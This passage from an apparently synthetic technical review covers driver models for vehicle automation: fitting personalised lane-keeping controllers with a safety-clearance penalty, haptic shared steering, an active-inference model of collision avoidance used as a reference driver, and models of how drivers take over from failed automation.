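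The data constrain driver 1's offset more tightly than they constrain a and b separately. The interval for a is 16 centimetres wide, but the interval for the offset is only 5 to 8 centimetres wide at any curvature the driver met, because a change in a can compensate for a change in b. Adding 10 to b and subtracting 7 centimetres from a leaves the offset unchanged on a bend of 143 metres' radius. It moves the car 3 centimetres further out on the gentlest curve and 3 centimetres further in on the tightest. The best controller missed driver 1's recorded paths by 16 centimetres on average, so shifts this small barely affect the score. The plausible pairs therefore form a long, thin ridge on a graph of a against b.

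The ridge does no harm on curves like the recorded ones, because there the controller uses only the sum, but it matters on other curves. The formula puts both drivers 19 centimetres inside the lane centre on a left-hand bend of 150 metres' radius. On a right-hand bend of the same radius, it puts driver 1 at 42 centimetres inside and driver 2 at only 10. Driver 1's interval there would be about 30 centimetres wide, even if people cut right-hand bends by the same rule as left-hand ones. The alert and fearful drivers in the car-following example also behaved alike until a warning light created a new situation. Recording a few right-hand bends, or some very gentle ones, would shorten the ridge far more than recording another sixteen curves like the first sixteen.

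### A penalty that turns doubt into clearance

A controller that copies a driver faithfully will also copy the driver's close passes. Kim and colleagues left out recordings that broke their safety limits, but a fitted controller can still run nearer the edge than the driver did. They therefore defined a warning zone that begins when the car's body comes within 25 centimetres of a lane boundary. Each curve adds a cost of ((0.25 − c) / 0.25)², where c is the smallest clearance in metres, and nothing if c is above 0.25. The probability of each candidate is then multiplied by

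w = e^(−225 × total cost)

A candidate that leaves 24 centimetres on one curve keeps 70% of its weight, one that leaves 22 centimetres keeps 4%, and one that leaves 20 centimetres keeps about 0.01%.

The penalty reduced the share of driver 1's posterior samples that entered the warning zone on at least one of the sixteen curves from 79.3% to 29.1%. Most of the remaining entries were small, and clearance was at least 18 centimetres in every sample. The penalty reduced the weight of samples with long look-ahead distances at high speed, because a controller that aims far ahead turns in early and passes too close to the inside of the bend. The installed controller had entered the zone on two fast curves, with a clearance of 22 centimetres on each, and the penalty raised these clearances to 27 and 28 centimetres. The controller's average lateral error against the recordings changed by at most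 0.009 metres on any curve.

The size of the safety margin depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose that at some speed the recordings leave five look-ahead distances equally plausible: 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 metres. The average is 22. If only the 26-metre version enters the warning zone and the penalty all but rules it out, the average falls to 21 and the car turns in a little later. If the recordings had left only 21, 22 and 23 metres plausible, none of them would enter the zone and the average would stay at 22. In general, the change in an installed value is

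new average − old average = Cov(value, w) / average of w

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how the value and the weight vary together across the unpenalised samples. A value that hardly varies can hardly move.

The same thing happened on the recorded curves. On a 120-metre bend at 60 km/h, the single best-fitting controller had 27 centimetres of clearance, but 17% of the samples entered the zone, and the penalty gave the installed controller 3 more centimetres. On a 100-metre bend at 42 km/h, only 0.1% of samples entered the zone, and the penalty changed almost nothing. Across the sixteen curves, the added clearance had a correlation of 0.96 with the spread in clearance before the penalty. A conventional fit keeps one best set of values, so the penalty adds clearance only if that set enters the zone. This happened on the 130-metre bend at 70 km/h, where the penalty moved the conventional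 fit's clearance from 19 centimetres to about 25, the edge of the zone.

This is a sensible approach for a driver who has supplied only a few recordings. With fewer curves, the range of plausible values widens and the controller becomes more cautious without anyone setting a margin by hand. But the margin depends on how well the range is estimated. If the researchers had widened the assumed errors less, both would have been smaller. The penalised values also no longer describe only the driver, since driver 1's look-ahead distance at 70 km/h partly reflects the researchers' wish for clearance. The comparison between the two drivers still holds, because the penalty shortened driver 1's distances and brought them closer to driver 2's.

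### Three unseen curves on a real wheel

For the final test, the controller ran on a small computer of the kind used in prototype cars. It sent commands to a physical steering wheel, while the car and road were simulated. Each steering calculation took less than 27 millionths of a second. Although the wheel followed its commands about 0.13 seconds late, the car stayed within 7 centimetres, on average, of the path the fitting model had predicted.

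The baseline was the same pure pursuit rule with no personal data. It followed the lane centre with a one-second look-ahead. Each controller drove each curve five times. The table gives the average distance from the driver's own recordings, in metres.

| Test curve | Driver 1, baseline | Driver 1, fitted | Driver 2, baseline | Driver 2, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 m radius, 39 km/h | 0.175 | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
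| 170 m radius, 55 km/h | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.111 |
| 140 m radius, 65 km/h | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.107 |

The fitted controller was closer every time, though by only 6 millimetres for driver 1 on the 170-metre curve. Its clearance never fell below 45 centimetres.

These results are weaker evidence of personal differences than they seem. Both drivers cut corners and the baseline never does, so a single controller fitted to both drivers would probably have beaten it too. On all three test curves, the two drivers' preferred lines lie within about 4 centimetres of each other, because the radii are close to the one at which both drivers prefer the same line. Testing driver 2's controller against driver 1's recordings would have shown how much of the gain came from fitting the individual driver. The test curves were also all left-hand bends and lay within the range of the fitted ones.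 With only two drivers, the study can't show how much people in general differ.

### Two pushes on one wheel

Nobody held the wheel during that test. In a car with lane-keeping assistance the driver does hold it, and the assistant has to steer together with someone who is also steering. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe two ways of doing this. In input mixing, a computer blends the two commands before they reach the wheels:

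command = λ × driver + (1 − λ) × automation

The driver has full control when λ is 1, and the automation has full control when λ is 0. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering column while the driver turns the wheel, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can resist it.

Okamoto and Tsiotras (2019), in *Data-driven human driver lateral control models*, favour the haptic method for lane keeping because the driver always stays in control. They suspect that input mixing suits emergencies better, when avoiding the crash matters more than the driver's preferences. A driver model for a haptic system must predict the force on the wheel. Many cheap simulators record only the wheel's angle, so the paper calculates the force from the angle and the mechanics of the wheel. It also avoids deep neural networks, because earlier ones had needed 12 hours of simulated driving or 72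 hours on real roads.

Production lane-keeping systems have mostly modeled the car and the road but not the driver. Claveau and Chevrel (2022), in *Conduite coopérative voire automatisée des véhicules roulants*, warn that such an assistant may work against the driver and make the whole system unstable. Along with Sentouh, Saleh and Mars, they belong to a French group that has spent more than a decade building driver models into the controller.

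### The driver model inside the controller

*A Sensorimotor Driver Model for Steering Control*, an early paper from this work, describes a driver who uses sight and the feel of the wheel. The visual inputs are the angles to a near point and a far point, as in two-point models of steering. The driver's response passes through a delay and a simple model of the arm muscles to produce a force on the wheel.

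Okamoto and Tsiotras give a version with numbers in *A New Hybrid Sensorimotor Driver Model with Model Predictive Control*. The driver aims for a turning force of 28 newton metres per radian of far angle, so a far point 3 degrees to the left calls for about 1.5 newton metres. The near angle adds a correction that is much stronger while the angle is changing than when it is steady. The delay is 0.04 seconds, and the muscles take roughly another 0.12 seconds to respond. Without the far point, the simulated driver had trouble following a winding course at 50 km/h.

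The first paper estimated the model's unknown parameters from simulated car trajectories. Saleh, Chevrel and colleagues (2011), in *Human-like cybernetic driver model for lane keeping*, then fitted the model to human drivers in a simulator and found that it remained valid over a wide range of speeds. Inga, Flad and colleagues, in *Gray-Box Driver Modeling and Prediction*, tested the benefit of a fixed structure with one student who drove the same left turn four times. Their model builds steering from a small set of standard movements and uses a network only to choose among them. They trained it on each possible pair of runs and tested it on the other two. Its average error on unseen runs was 2.6 degrees of steering-wheel angle, compared with 7.9 degrees for a plain neural network. The plain network did worse for all six pairs, although both models had fitted their training runs about equally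 well.

The designer joins the driver model to the model of car and road. In Claveau and Chevrel's version, the joint model has 21 parameters, eight of them for the driver. A standard optimisation method then chooses how strongly the assistant should respond to each thing it can measure. It keeps lane errors small, limits sideways acceleration for comfort and divides the effort between driver and assistant in a set proportion. It also takes account of conflict, which the designers define through the angle between the two forces over time:

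cos θ = (assistant · driver) / (|assistant| × |driver|)

The dot means multiplying the two forces at each moment and adding up the products. If the forces stay in proportion, θ is 0 degrees when they push the same way and 180 degrees when they push opposite ways. Suppose both push with the same constant force, the assistant to the left during the first two seconds of a bend and the driver to the left during the second and third. They overlap for only one second, so cos θ is 0.5 and θ is 60 degrees. If the driver also pushes right during the first second, θ is 90 degrees.

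The evidence that this helps is encouraging but thin. *Shared steering control between a driver and an automation* reports better lane keeping in a test with one participant. The assistant remained stable even when the driver model was quite inaccurate. *A psychophysiology-based driver model for the design of driving assistance systems* compares assistants with and without the driver model. When the assistant steered strongly, drivers' actions were 27% more coherent with those of the assistant that included the model. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* also concludes that driver models reduce steering conflict between driver and assistant, but notes that few of the tests were in real vehicles.

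### What a wrong driver model feels like

Harmankaya (2023) describes the most familiar conflict, which is that conventional assistants often hold strictly to the lane centre while drivers don't. On the tightest of Kim and colleagues' curves, driver 1 wants to be 34 centimetres inside the lane centre. If an assistant following the centre pushed back with 2 newton metres of torque for every metre of deviation, driver 1 would have to hold about 0.7 newton metres against it throughout the bend.

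An assistant that follows the right path can still steer at the wrong time or with the wrong strength. At 60 km/h, driver 1's aim point is 1.1 seconds ahead and driver 2's is 0.5. With driver 2 at the wheel, an assistant fitted to driver 1 would start each bend more than half a second early, much as in the 60-degree example. If the designer assumes a driver who corrects gently and the real one corrects firmly, the combined steering of driver and assistant may be strong enough to make the car weave. *Online driver model parameter identification using the Lyapunov approach based shared control* lists the situations in which driver and automation typically conflict: handovers of control, sudden manoeuvres that one of them did not predict, and sharp curves.

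Even a correct model can go out of date, because drivers adapt to the assistant. In *Cybernetic driver modeling for the realization of haptic shared control*, a thesis from the French group, drivers responded to the force on the wheel and gradually changed their internal model of how the car responds. A controller fitted to sixteen curves of unassisted driving describes the driver before that change. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) accounts for part of this adaptation by modelling a driver who is guided by both the road ahead and the forces in the wheel, with a weight on each.

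Refitting the model during assisted driving creates a new problem, because the driver and the assistant both turn the wheel. In *Driving with a Haptic Guidance System in Degraded Visibility Conditions* (2022), fifteen people drove a winding road for ten minutes in each of four conditions, in clear air or fog and with or without an assistant. The assistant supplied half the steering effort, which was not enough to get round the bends alone. The researchers then estimated how strongly each person responded to the far point and to the near point. Both estimates shifted with the conditions in line with how people drove. But from the wheel's angle alone, the researchers could not tell whether a change in how much the car wandered came from the driver anticipating less or from the assistant. Measuring the driver's force separately would supply the missing information, and their simulator had a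 sensor that could do this.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares manual steering, haptic shared control and traded control in the same drivers. In traded control, only one party steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver's torque on the wheel exceeds 0.2 newton metres, and gradually resumes once the torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. After each assisted drive, drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had felt sufficiently in control, so the researchers can compare the ratings with the steering.

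Traded control spares the driver from steering against the automation for long, but a mismatch in preferred path would then cause interruptions. With the 0.7 newton metres in the example above, driver 1 would switch the automation off in the middle of the bend. It would switch back on as soon as driver 1 relaxed, and steer towards its own path again.

Some assistants deliberately steer differently from the driver. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), 48 people drove a simulated race car while sharing the wheel with an automated system that followed its own line around the track. The system was meant to teach them advanced driving, which they could not learn from a copy of their own steering. For everyday lane keeping, Kim and colleagues leave whether drivers accept the assistant to future work. As a first test, their two drivers could each steer with their own assistant, the other driver's and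 the one that follows the lane centre, while a sensor records how hard they push against each.

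## Avoiding a sudden collision: behaviour that ordinary driving data barely contain

None of the sixteen curves used to fit Kim and colleagues' steering assistant contained an emergency, so its controller is weak evidence of what the same driver would do if an oncoming car crossed the line. The driver might steer by the same rule, only harder, or do something quite different. Recorded traffic rarely shows which, so researchers stage emergencies in simulators.

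### Truck drivers on a slippery road

Markkula, Benderius and Wahde (2014), in *Comparing and validating models of driver steering behaviour in collision avoidance*, noted that hardly anyone had tested steering models against human steering in realistic near-crashes. In their simulator, a vehicle ahead braked on a winter road with so little grip that drivers had to steer round it. Twenty-four truck drivers each performed this manoeuvre twelve times at 80 km/h, and the researchers fitted each model to each driver separately.

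Four of the models came from earlier work and adjusted the steering continuously, as most models of lane keeping do. The swerve was better described by a much simpler model, in which the driver judges the situation once and turns the wheel out and back in a single pulse, without correcting it on the way. Large pulses took about as long as small ones. The wheel's peak speed in degrees per second was roughly 2.2 times its peak angle in degrees, so a 100-degree swerve reached about 220 degrees per second. Once past the obstacle, drivers mostly steered against the truck's rotation until the rotation stopped. Markkula, Benderius and Wahde concluded that an internal model of the vehicle may explain less in a near-crash than in routine driving, because drivers may respond directly to whatever they notice most.

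Schumann and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their simulated driver uses an internal model of both cars to plan six seconds ahead, and it fails when it cannot see, predict or plan well enough. They started from a model of ordinary driving in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024). That model dealt with blocked views and glances away from the road, but it would have reacted to emergencies faster than people do.

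### One step of 0.2 seconds

The simulated driver goes through the same routine five times a second. It begins by looking at the other car, and it cannot perceive looming below 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide, this means that the smallest closing speed the driver can notice is

smallest closing speed ≈ 0.00125 × distance²

in metres and metres per second. At 22.5 metres it is about 0.6 metres per second, and at 80 metres it is 8. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a short build-up. A driver 22.5 metres behind can notice after about 0.4 seconds, but a driver almost 90 metres behind needs nearly two seconds.

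The modelled driver then uses a particle filter to predict what the other car will do. The filter represents a belief by a set of samples, or particles, instead of a formula. Each of the 75 particles is one possible position, speed and heading of the other car. The computer moves every particle forward with the equations of a simple car and adds random changes in acceleration and steering, which produces 75 different futures. Because these futures come from the physics of a car, they include collisions that nobody recorded and that the learned car-following model could not represent.

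Random steering would send some of the 75 futures into the driver's lane even in calm traffic, and a driver who gave them all equal weight would treat every oncoming car as a threat. The filter therefore favours futures in which the other car follows the traffic rules. In the supplement to an earlier version of Schumann, Engström and colleagues' *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, an oncoming car in the wrong lane gets a weight of 0.02 and one off the road gets 0.01. If 15 of the 75 futures cross the line, they make up 20% of the unweighted belief but only 0.5% of the weighted one. The final version also reduces the weight of futures that are heading towards a violation, and it compares each future with what the other car is doing now. Once that car has crossed the line, a future in which it stays there loses no weight, so the driver stops relying on it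 to follow the rules.

Next, the driver checks its current plan against these futures. Each plan has a value, which falls when the futures go against the driver's preferences. The shortfall from the best possible value is the model's measure of surprise, and it accumulates:

E(now) = E(before) + λ × (best possible value − expected value of the current plan)

When E reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan and E returns to zero. Psychologists call this evidence accumulation, and use it to explain why people respond faster to stronger signals. With the published λ, E reaches 1 when the shortfalls add up to about 890,000. Suppose two cars approach each other at 64 km/h each, and the driver is certain that they will collide in three seconds. Under the penalties in the table below, the total passes 890,000 after two steps, or 0.4 seconds. If only one future in five ends in the collision, the total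 takes about 1.6 seconds to pass 890,000.

Until E reaches 1, the driver keeps the old plan and adds one step at the end. A new plan consists of 30 accelerations and 30 steering movements. To find one, the model draws 100 random plans, keeps the ten best, draws 100 more that resemble those ten, and repeats this for ten rounds. The driver carries out the best of these roughly 1,000 plans, though a much better plan may exist. Schumann and colleagues intend this limited search to represent how little people can plan under time pressure.

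If the new plan calls for braking, the 0.2-second pedal change still comes on top.

### What the simulated driver trades off

The best plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy, which in these situations depends almost entirely on keeping the total penalty small. For speed and acceleration, the penalty is the squared difference from the preferred value, divided by twice the square of a tolerance. Calculating a few cases shows why the driver sometimes brakes and sometimes swerves.

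| Situation | Penalty for each 0.2-second step |
|---|---|
| 10 metres per second below the chosen speed | 200 |
| 25 metres per second below the chosen speed | 1,250 |
| Braking at 3 metres per second squared | 450 |
| Braking at 8 metres per second squared | 3,200 |
| On a lane line or in the opposing lane | 1,000 |
| Off the road | 15,000 |
| After a crash at a closing speed of 10 metres per second | 10,000 |
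| After a head-on crash at a closing speed of 36 metres per second | about 30,600 |

At 10 metres per second, the penalty for lost speed when stopping behind an obstacle is at most 200 per step, which is less than the penalty for straddling a lane line, so the driver brakes. At 25 metres per second, the penalty for a complete stop is 1,250 per step, and more still for hard braking, so a brief lane change becomes attractive. The penalty after a crash applies to every remaining step, so the driver brakes even when braking can only soften the impact.

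Schumann and colleagues list 26 main parameters. They took about half, including the looming threshold, from earlier work and set thirteen by hand, including λ and most of the penalties. For most of the thirteen, they tried only three or four values and kept those that best matched the broad pattern of human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses the line. They then used the same values for a third situation, at an intersection.

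### A braking car ahead

In the first situation, both cars travel at the same speed until the one in front brakes to a stop. The researchers combined four speeds with seven time gaps from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds and ran each of the 28 combinations 32 times, for 896 simulations. They could compare the results only with two published regression lines, not with individual recordings. One line came from a meta-analysis of brake response times in simulator and field studies, and the other from real rear-end emergencies recorded in the United States and Africa.

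In one run, the driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, when that car brakes. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total delay of 1.4 seconds.

Across all the runs, response times grew with the time gap, closely matching the meta-analysis. The simulated driver also braked harder when the situation was more urgent at the start of braking, as real drivers do. At gaps of 1.5 seconds or less, response times levelled off at about one second. The simulated driver crashed only at the shortest gap, 0.5 seconds, but the meta-analysis has no data for gaps that short.

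The choice between braking and swerving followed the penalties in the table. The driver mostly braked at low speed and swerved at high speed, and at 15 metres per second it swerved more often when the gap was short. Earlier studies suggest the same general tendency in people, but nobody has measured how people's choice depends on the exact speed and gap, so this part of the result is still a prediction.

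In a second example, at 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, the driver perceived the braking after only 0.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to a smaller distance, but the gap was longer, at 25 metres compared with 22.5 in the first example. The random draws in the driver's beliefs may explain the quick perception instead.

Before each run of the earlier version, the researchers also adjusted how hard the modelled driver expected the car in front might brake, so that the driver would have chosen the starting gap. A driver following at half a second therefore doesn't expect hard braking. This is plausible, but it means that no single set of parameter values describes the driver in all 28 combinations.

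### An oncoming car that crosses the line

Human recordings exist for the second situation, in which an oncoming car unexpectedly steers towards the driver's lane. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, studied how drivers responded to this in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The oncoming car took one of three paths. On the steep path, it crossed in front of the participant at a sharp angle, leaving an escape route through the opposite lane. On the shallow path, it entered the participant's lane only partly, leaving room on the shoulder side. On the medium path, it headed straight for the participant. The two cars were always about five seconds from collision when the incursion began. Each participant faced only one path, so the study yielded 21 or 22 demonstrations per path.

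Most people escaped through the opposite lane on the steep path and towards the shoulder on the shallow path, but most crashed on the medium path. The simulated driver, run 64 times on each path, did the same, and its median response times were close to the human drivers'.

A crash on the medium path shows where the simulated driver goes wrong. At the first re-plan, 1.8 seconds before impact, it braked sharply and steered slightly towards the shoulder because it still predicted that the other car would return to its own lane. The second re-plan, 1.2 seconds before impact, mostly continued this braking. With 0.8 seconds left, the cars were on a collision course with almost no sideways offset, and another re-plan 0.4 seconds before impact found no way to avoid the crash.

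Human drivers also responded late, typically braking or steering 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to turn, which left them 0.5 to 1.7 seconds to avoid a collision. Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes on the medium path to uncertainty about where the oncoming car would go next, which left drivers no clear escape route.

When Schumann and colleagues let the driver consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate on the medium path also fell, from 82.3% to 51.6%. On the shallow path it fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, which in 64 runs is a change from four crashes to two and could easily be chance. (The 82.3% cannot come from 64 runs, though it would fit 79 crashes in 96, but the drop is too large for this to matter.) About half of the medium-path runs still ended in a crash, so limited planning explains only part of the failures.

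The model did worst on the timing of steering. Real drivers steered later on the steep path than on the shallow one, but the simulated driver did not. On the shallow path, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Many participants may have escaped the steep incursion mainly by braking and steered only at the end, while the simulated driver relied more on steering. Its penalties may therefore be wrong for some of these people, even though it crashed about as often as the participants did.

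### An intersection the parameters had not seen

The data for the third situation came from a Canadian simulator study, *Driver Response to Right Turning Path Intrusions at Signalized Intersections* (Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues, 2020), in which 52 people drove towards a green light. A car from the right turned into their lane against a red light without giving way. In one variant the car had been waiting at the stop line and pulled out when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other it approached without stopping and crossed the line when the participant was about 1.5 seconds away.

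Each participant went through three of these events, but response times and crash rates changed with repetition, so Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first event. That left 26 people per variant. The researchers ran the simulated driver 96 times on each variant.

Like people, the simulated driver avoided most crashes with the car that had been waiting but often crashed with the one that had not stopped. It also responded faster to the moving car, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. Dinakar, Muttart and colleagues (2026), in *Driver response times to turn-in-path events from real world responses*, found the same relationship on real roads, where drivers responded faster when the time to contact was shorter.

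The simulated driver crashed slightly less often than people did with the car that had not stopped. About a tenth of the participants in that variant, two or three people, crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not simulate distraction. The comparison of steering times is also less certain because Schumann and colleagues had to guess how the angle of the steering wheel translated into the angle of the wheels, which Ziraldo and colleagues had not reported.

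The strongest evidence for the model is that thirteen values the researchers had chosen for cars ahead and oncoming cars also produced human-like crash rates and timing for a car coming from the side. But for the intersection, they had to add the rule that a turning car normally gives way. When they removed the preference for lawful futures, the simulated driver responded faster and avoided nearly every crash. The model therefore matched people's crashes at the intersection partly because of a rule that had played no role in the first two situations. Adding the rule is reasonable because it is common knowledge among drivers, but how strongly they rely on it is an empirical question, and neither the list of 26 parameters nor the sensitivity analysis includes the strength of the norms.

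### Removing one mechanism at a time

To find out what each mechanism contributes, Schumann and colleagues removed them one by one and repeated all the simulations.

| Mechanism removed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Responses became far too fast everywhere. Most runs on the shallow path ended in a crash, and none did with the car that had not stopped at the intersection. |
| Randomness in predicting the other car | There were no crashes with oncoming or turning cars, and the driver almost always swerved towards the opposite lane, whatever the other car's path. |
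| Preference for lawful futures | Crashes fell on the medium path, rose on the shallow path and almost disappeared at the intersection. |
| Looming, replaced by direct perception of distance and speed | Braking came too early at long gaps behind a braking car. |
| Looming threshold only | The result was nearly the same as without looming. |
| Pedal change | Braking started about 0.2 seconds earlier. |
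| Value of gaining information | Nothing changed significantly except response times behind a braking car. |

Without evidence accumulation, the driver re-plans at every step and brakes as soon as it sees a hazard. On the shallow path, it can't yet tell which side will be free, so it keeps braking until it stops. A stationary car cannot move sideways, so the oncoming car hits it. Evidence accumulation delays the reaction, which gives the driver time to see which side will stay open. The same delay is harmful at the intersection, where reacting at once would have prevented every crash.

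Without randomness, the simulated driver expects the other car to follow a single path. It swerves early and avoids every crash, but only because the oncoming car kept going. If that car had turned back into its own lane, the early swerve could have caused a collision. Real drivers can't know what the other car will do, and Schumann and colleagues argue that the drivers' hesitation on the medium path is a sensible response to this uncertainty.

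The preference for lawful futures also matters when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier version, Schumann and colleagues ran 20 simulations in which an oncoming car simply stayed in its lane. With the full model, the simulated driver drove straight on in all but one simulation, where it reacted unnecessarily. Without the preference, it braked, moved towards the shoulder or did both.

For comparison, the researchers also tested ADAPT, a neural network trained on large traffic data sets to predict movement. It did not reproduce human behaviour well when the oncoming car crossed the line. The researchers attribute this to the network's training objective and to the rarity of emergencies in the data. The result fits the argument for structured models, but it covers only one network and one situation.

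### How much the hand-set values explain

Hand tuning makes it hard to say how much of the fit comes from theory. With thirteen adjustable values and two situations to match, a researcher could probably make even a partly wrong model fit. The intersection reduces this worry, and so does the sensitivity analysis. Schumann and colleagues varied the values over a roughly tenfold range, and no change produced a clearly better fit in all three situations. The fit depended most on λ and the penalty for crashing, and small changes in either made it much worse.

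The analysis also raises doubts about one of the main explanations, that people's planning is limited. Having the model consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate on the medium path by about 30 percentage points, but changing the number of plans had no statistically significant effect on how well the model fitted people. With 21 or 22 people per path, a large difference in crash rate can be hard to detect. If the true human crash rate were 80%, a group of 22 could easily show anything from about 63% to 97%. We therefore cannot tell from the human data how limited people's planning is. The figure of 1,000 plans also depends on the search method. A better method could find the same escape with 100 plans, and drivers presumably do not compare hundreds of sequences of 60 numbers.

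The crashes on the medium path similarly have several possible explanations. Less uncertainty, less trust in the rules or more planning would each reduce crashes, so a researcher could probably offset an error in one by adjusting another. Removing the mechanisms one at a time shows that each affects the result, but not how much each contributes to a real driver's failure. Testing more conditions would help, as varying target speed and visibility did in the tracking experiments. For example, the oncoming car could sometimes return to its lane, since a driver who trusts the rules and one who plans poorly should respond to this differently.

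Recording each person more often is of limited help, because people soon learn to expect the event, as they did in the Canadian study. The truck study, however, found that drivers steered in much the same way in surprising and repeated emergencies. Its fitted models used the recorded start time of each swerve, so the study mainly concerned how drivers steer once they begin to swerve. Repetition may therefore be useful for studying how drivers swerve, but not when they start.

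The truck study also suggests a further test for Schumann and colleagues' model. They compared crash rates, response times, choice of manoeuvre and braking strength, but not the shape of the steering movement. Their simulated driver follows a fixed plan between re-plans, a little like the truck drivers' uncorrected pulse. If it also turned the wheel in pulses of constant duration, that would support the idea that people plan their swerves. Otherwise, a direct response to what the driver sees would be the better explanation.

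### One driver instead of many

The simulated driver's response times varied less than people's in both the incursion and the intersection. Every simulation uses the same parameter values, so the only variation comes from random predictions and plans. Real participants also differ in eyesight, habits and caution, and a few were probably not paying attention. Schumann and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the accumulation of surprise or varying preferences between simulated drivers.

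Adding randomness to accumulation assumes that the same driver is sometimes quick and sometimes slow, while giving drivers different preferences assumes that some are always slow. The recordings cannot distinguish these explanations because each person experienced only one surprise. The model is least accurate for the slowest tenth of drivers, who matter more than the median to an engineer estimating how often a car will meet a very late braker.

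It matters which driver the model represents, because four of its seven creators worked at Waymo, which operates driverless cars and uses the model to assess how well they avoid crashes (Waymo, 2026). Waymo calls it ReD, for Reference Driver, and describes it as a benchmark of a careful and competent driver. Schumann and colleagues set its parameters to match ordinary participants in a simulator, most of whom crashed on the medium path. Those participants may have been competent drivers with no good way to avoid a collision, but matching the model to them doesn't establish that they were competent. A car could beat this benchmark on the medium path while crashing in half of its runs.

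Waymo also says that ReD is fully automated, does not rely on hand-coded rules and could run on thousands of scenarios. In the published model, the researchers coded the norms separately for each of the three situations. They think a general version based on map data is feasible, but did not build one, to save computation. A model for thousands of scenarios would need such a version, and the fit at the intersection shows how much can depend on the norms. The norms and some of the penalties may differ between countries. European drivers, for example, don't generally expect cars to turn right on a red light.

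### Whether the model needs active inference

Removing the value of gaining information, the term that sets active inference apart, had almost no effect. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it their model resembles belief-space model predictive control, a robotics method that plans ahead using probabilities for what the controller can't see. The model also updates its beliefs with ordinary probability rules instead of the free-energy version the theory describes. The measure of surprise that triggers a new plan is the amount by which the current plan falls short of the ideal one, which an engineer could define without the theory.

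Adding a looming threshold, random predictions, trust in traffic rules, delayed re-planning and a pedal delay to predictive control would produce nearly the same simulated driver. The experiments support this combination of limits on human performance. They could not have shown that people minimise free energy, because the other car followed a fixed path whatever drivers did, which left them almost no way to learn more about it.

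Schumann and colleagues keep the term because it does affect behaviour when something blocks the driver's view. They also point to actions that the simulations leave out. A driver facing an oncoming car can honk, flash the headlights or move slightly towards the shoulder, and then watch how the other driver responds. Testing whether people do this to gain information would require an oncoming car that reacts to them.

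## Taking over from automation: estimating a driver's state within seconds

The simulated driver in the collision study was already driving when the hazard appeared, and it had the same parameter values in every run. Someone who takes over from automation may have been reading a book a moment earlier. How well they drive over the next few seconds depends on how far they have recovered, which the car must estimate from very little driving.

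### Automation that fails without warning

McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, studied takeovers in a simulator with 64 people aged 19 to 65. The automation kept each person's car one second behind the car ahead at 65 mph (105 km/h). After five miles, the car ahead either braked, or changed lanes and revealed a stalled car. One group received a takeover request, while the other experienced a silent failure, in which nothing alerted them that the automation could no longer handle the situation.

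People took over sooner when the situation was more urgent. Median takeover times were longer after silent failures in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers regard these results as a best case because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused.

They then modelled when drivers began to brake, using evidence accumulation:

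change in A per second = k × ε − M + noise

ε is the difference between the looming a driver sees and the looming they expect, and braking begins when A reaches 1. The best fit had a k of 7.7 and an M of −0.3. If the image of the car ahead grows by 10% per second more than expected, A rises by 0.77 + 0.3 = 1.07 per second, so without noise the driver brakes after 0.9 seconds. With a 20% mismatch, the driver brakes after 0.5 seconds. Because M is negative, A would reach 1 after 3.3 seconds even if nothing unexpected happened. The extra 0.3 may stand for evidence other than looming, such as brake lights or the takeover request.

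The accumulation model matched the recorded distribution of response times more closely than a lognormal curve, a common description of reaction times that doesn't depend on what the driver sees. Its divergence from the recorded distribution was 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the lognormal curve, where zero is a perfect match. Both models' parameters came from the experiment they were tested on, so this comparison doesn't show how well either would predict new drivers.

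In 2022, Wei, McDonald, Garcia and Alambeigi used active inference to model how drivers respond when automation fails (*Modeling Driver Responses to Automation Failures With Active Inference*). *Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model to takeovers in a simulator. The model captured takeover times accurately, and the researchers then compared its parameters with participants' self-reports.

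People who reported more fatigue had model parameters that made them less certain whether they needed to take over, because they got less information about the situation from what they saw. People with better situation awareness had a more precise idea of their surroundings and how these would change. People with more trust in the automation associated a wider range of conditions with each type of situation. For example, they might regard both a steady gap and a slowly closing one as normal.

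These results link differences between people to differences between fitted models. They don't show whether the parameters would track one person's recovery during a takeover, as an assistance system would need them to.

### Four quantities that describe the driver

Sun and colleagues try to follow that recovery. Their model of a driver has four quantities that can change from moment to moment.

| Quantity | Range | Meaning |
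|---|---|---|
| Near noise | 0 to 1 m | Typical error in judging the distance to a vehicle close by |
| Far noise | 0 to 5 m | Typical error at 150 metres and beyond |
| Looming aversion | 0 to 10 | How strongly the driver avoids closing in on the vehicle ahead |
| Delay | 0 to 2 s | Time between choosing an action and carrying it out |

With a near noise of 0.5 metres and a far noise of 3 metres, the typical error is 0.6 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 2.0 metres at 100 metres. The simulated driver combines successive glimpses with a Kalman filter, like the target-tracking model.

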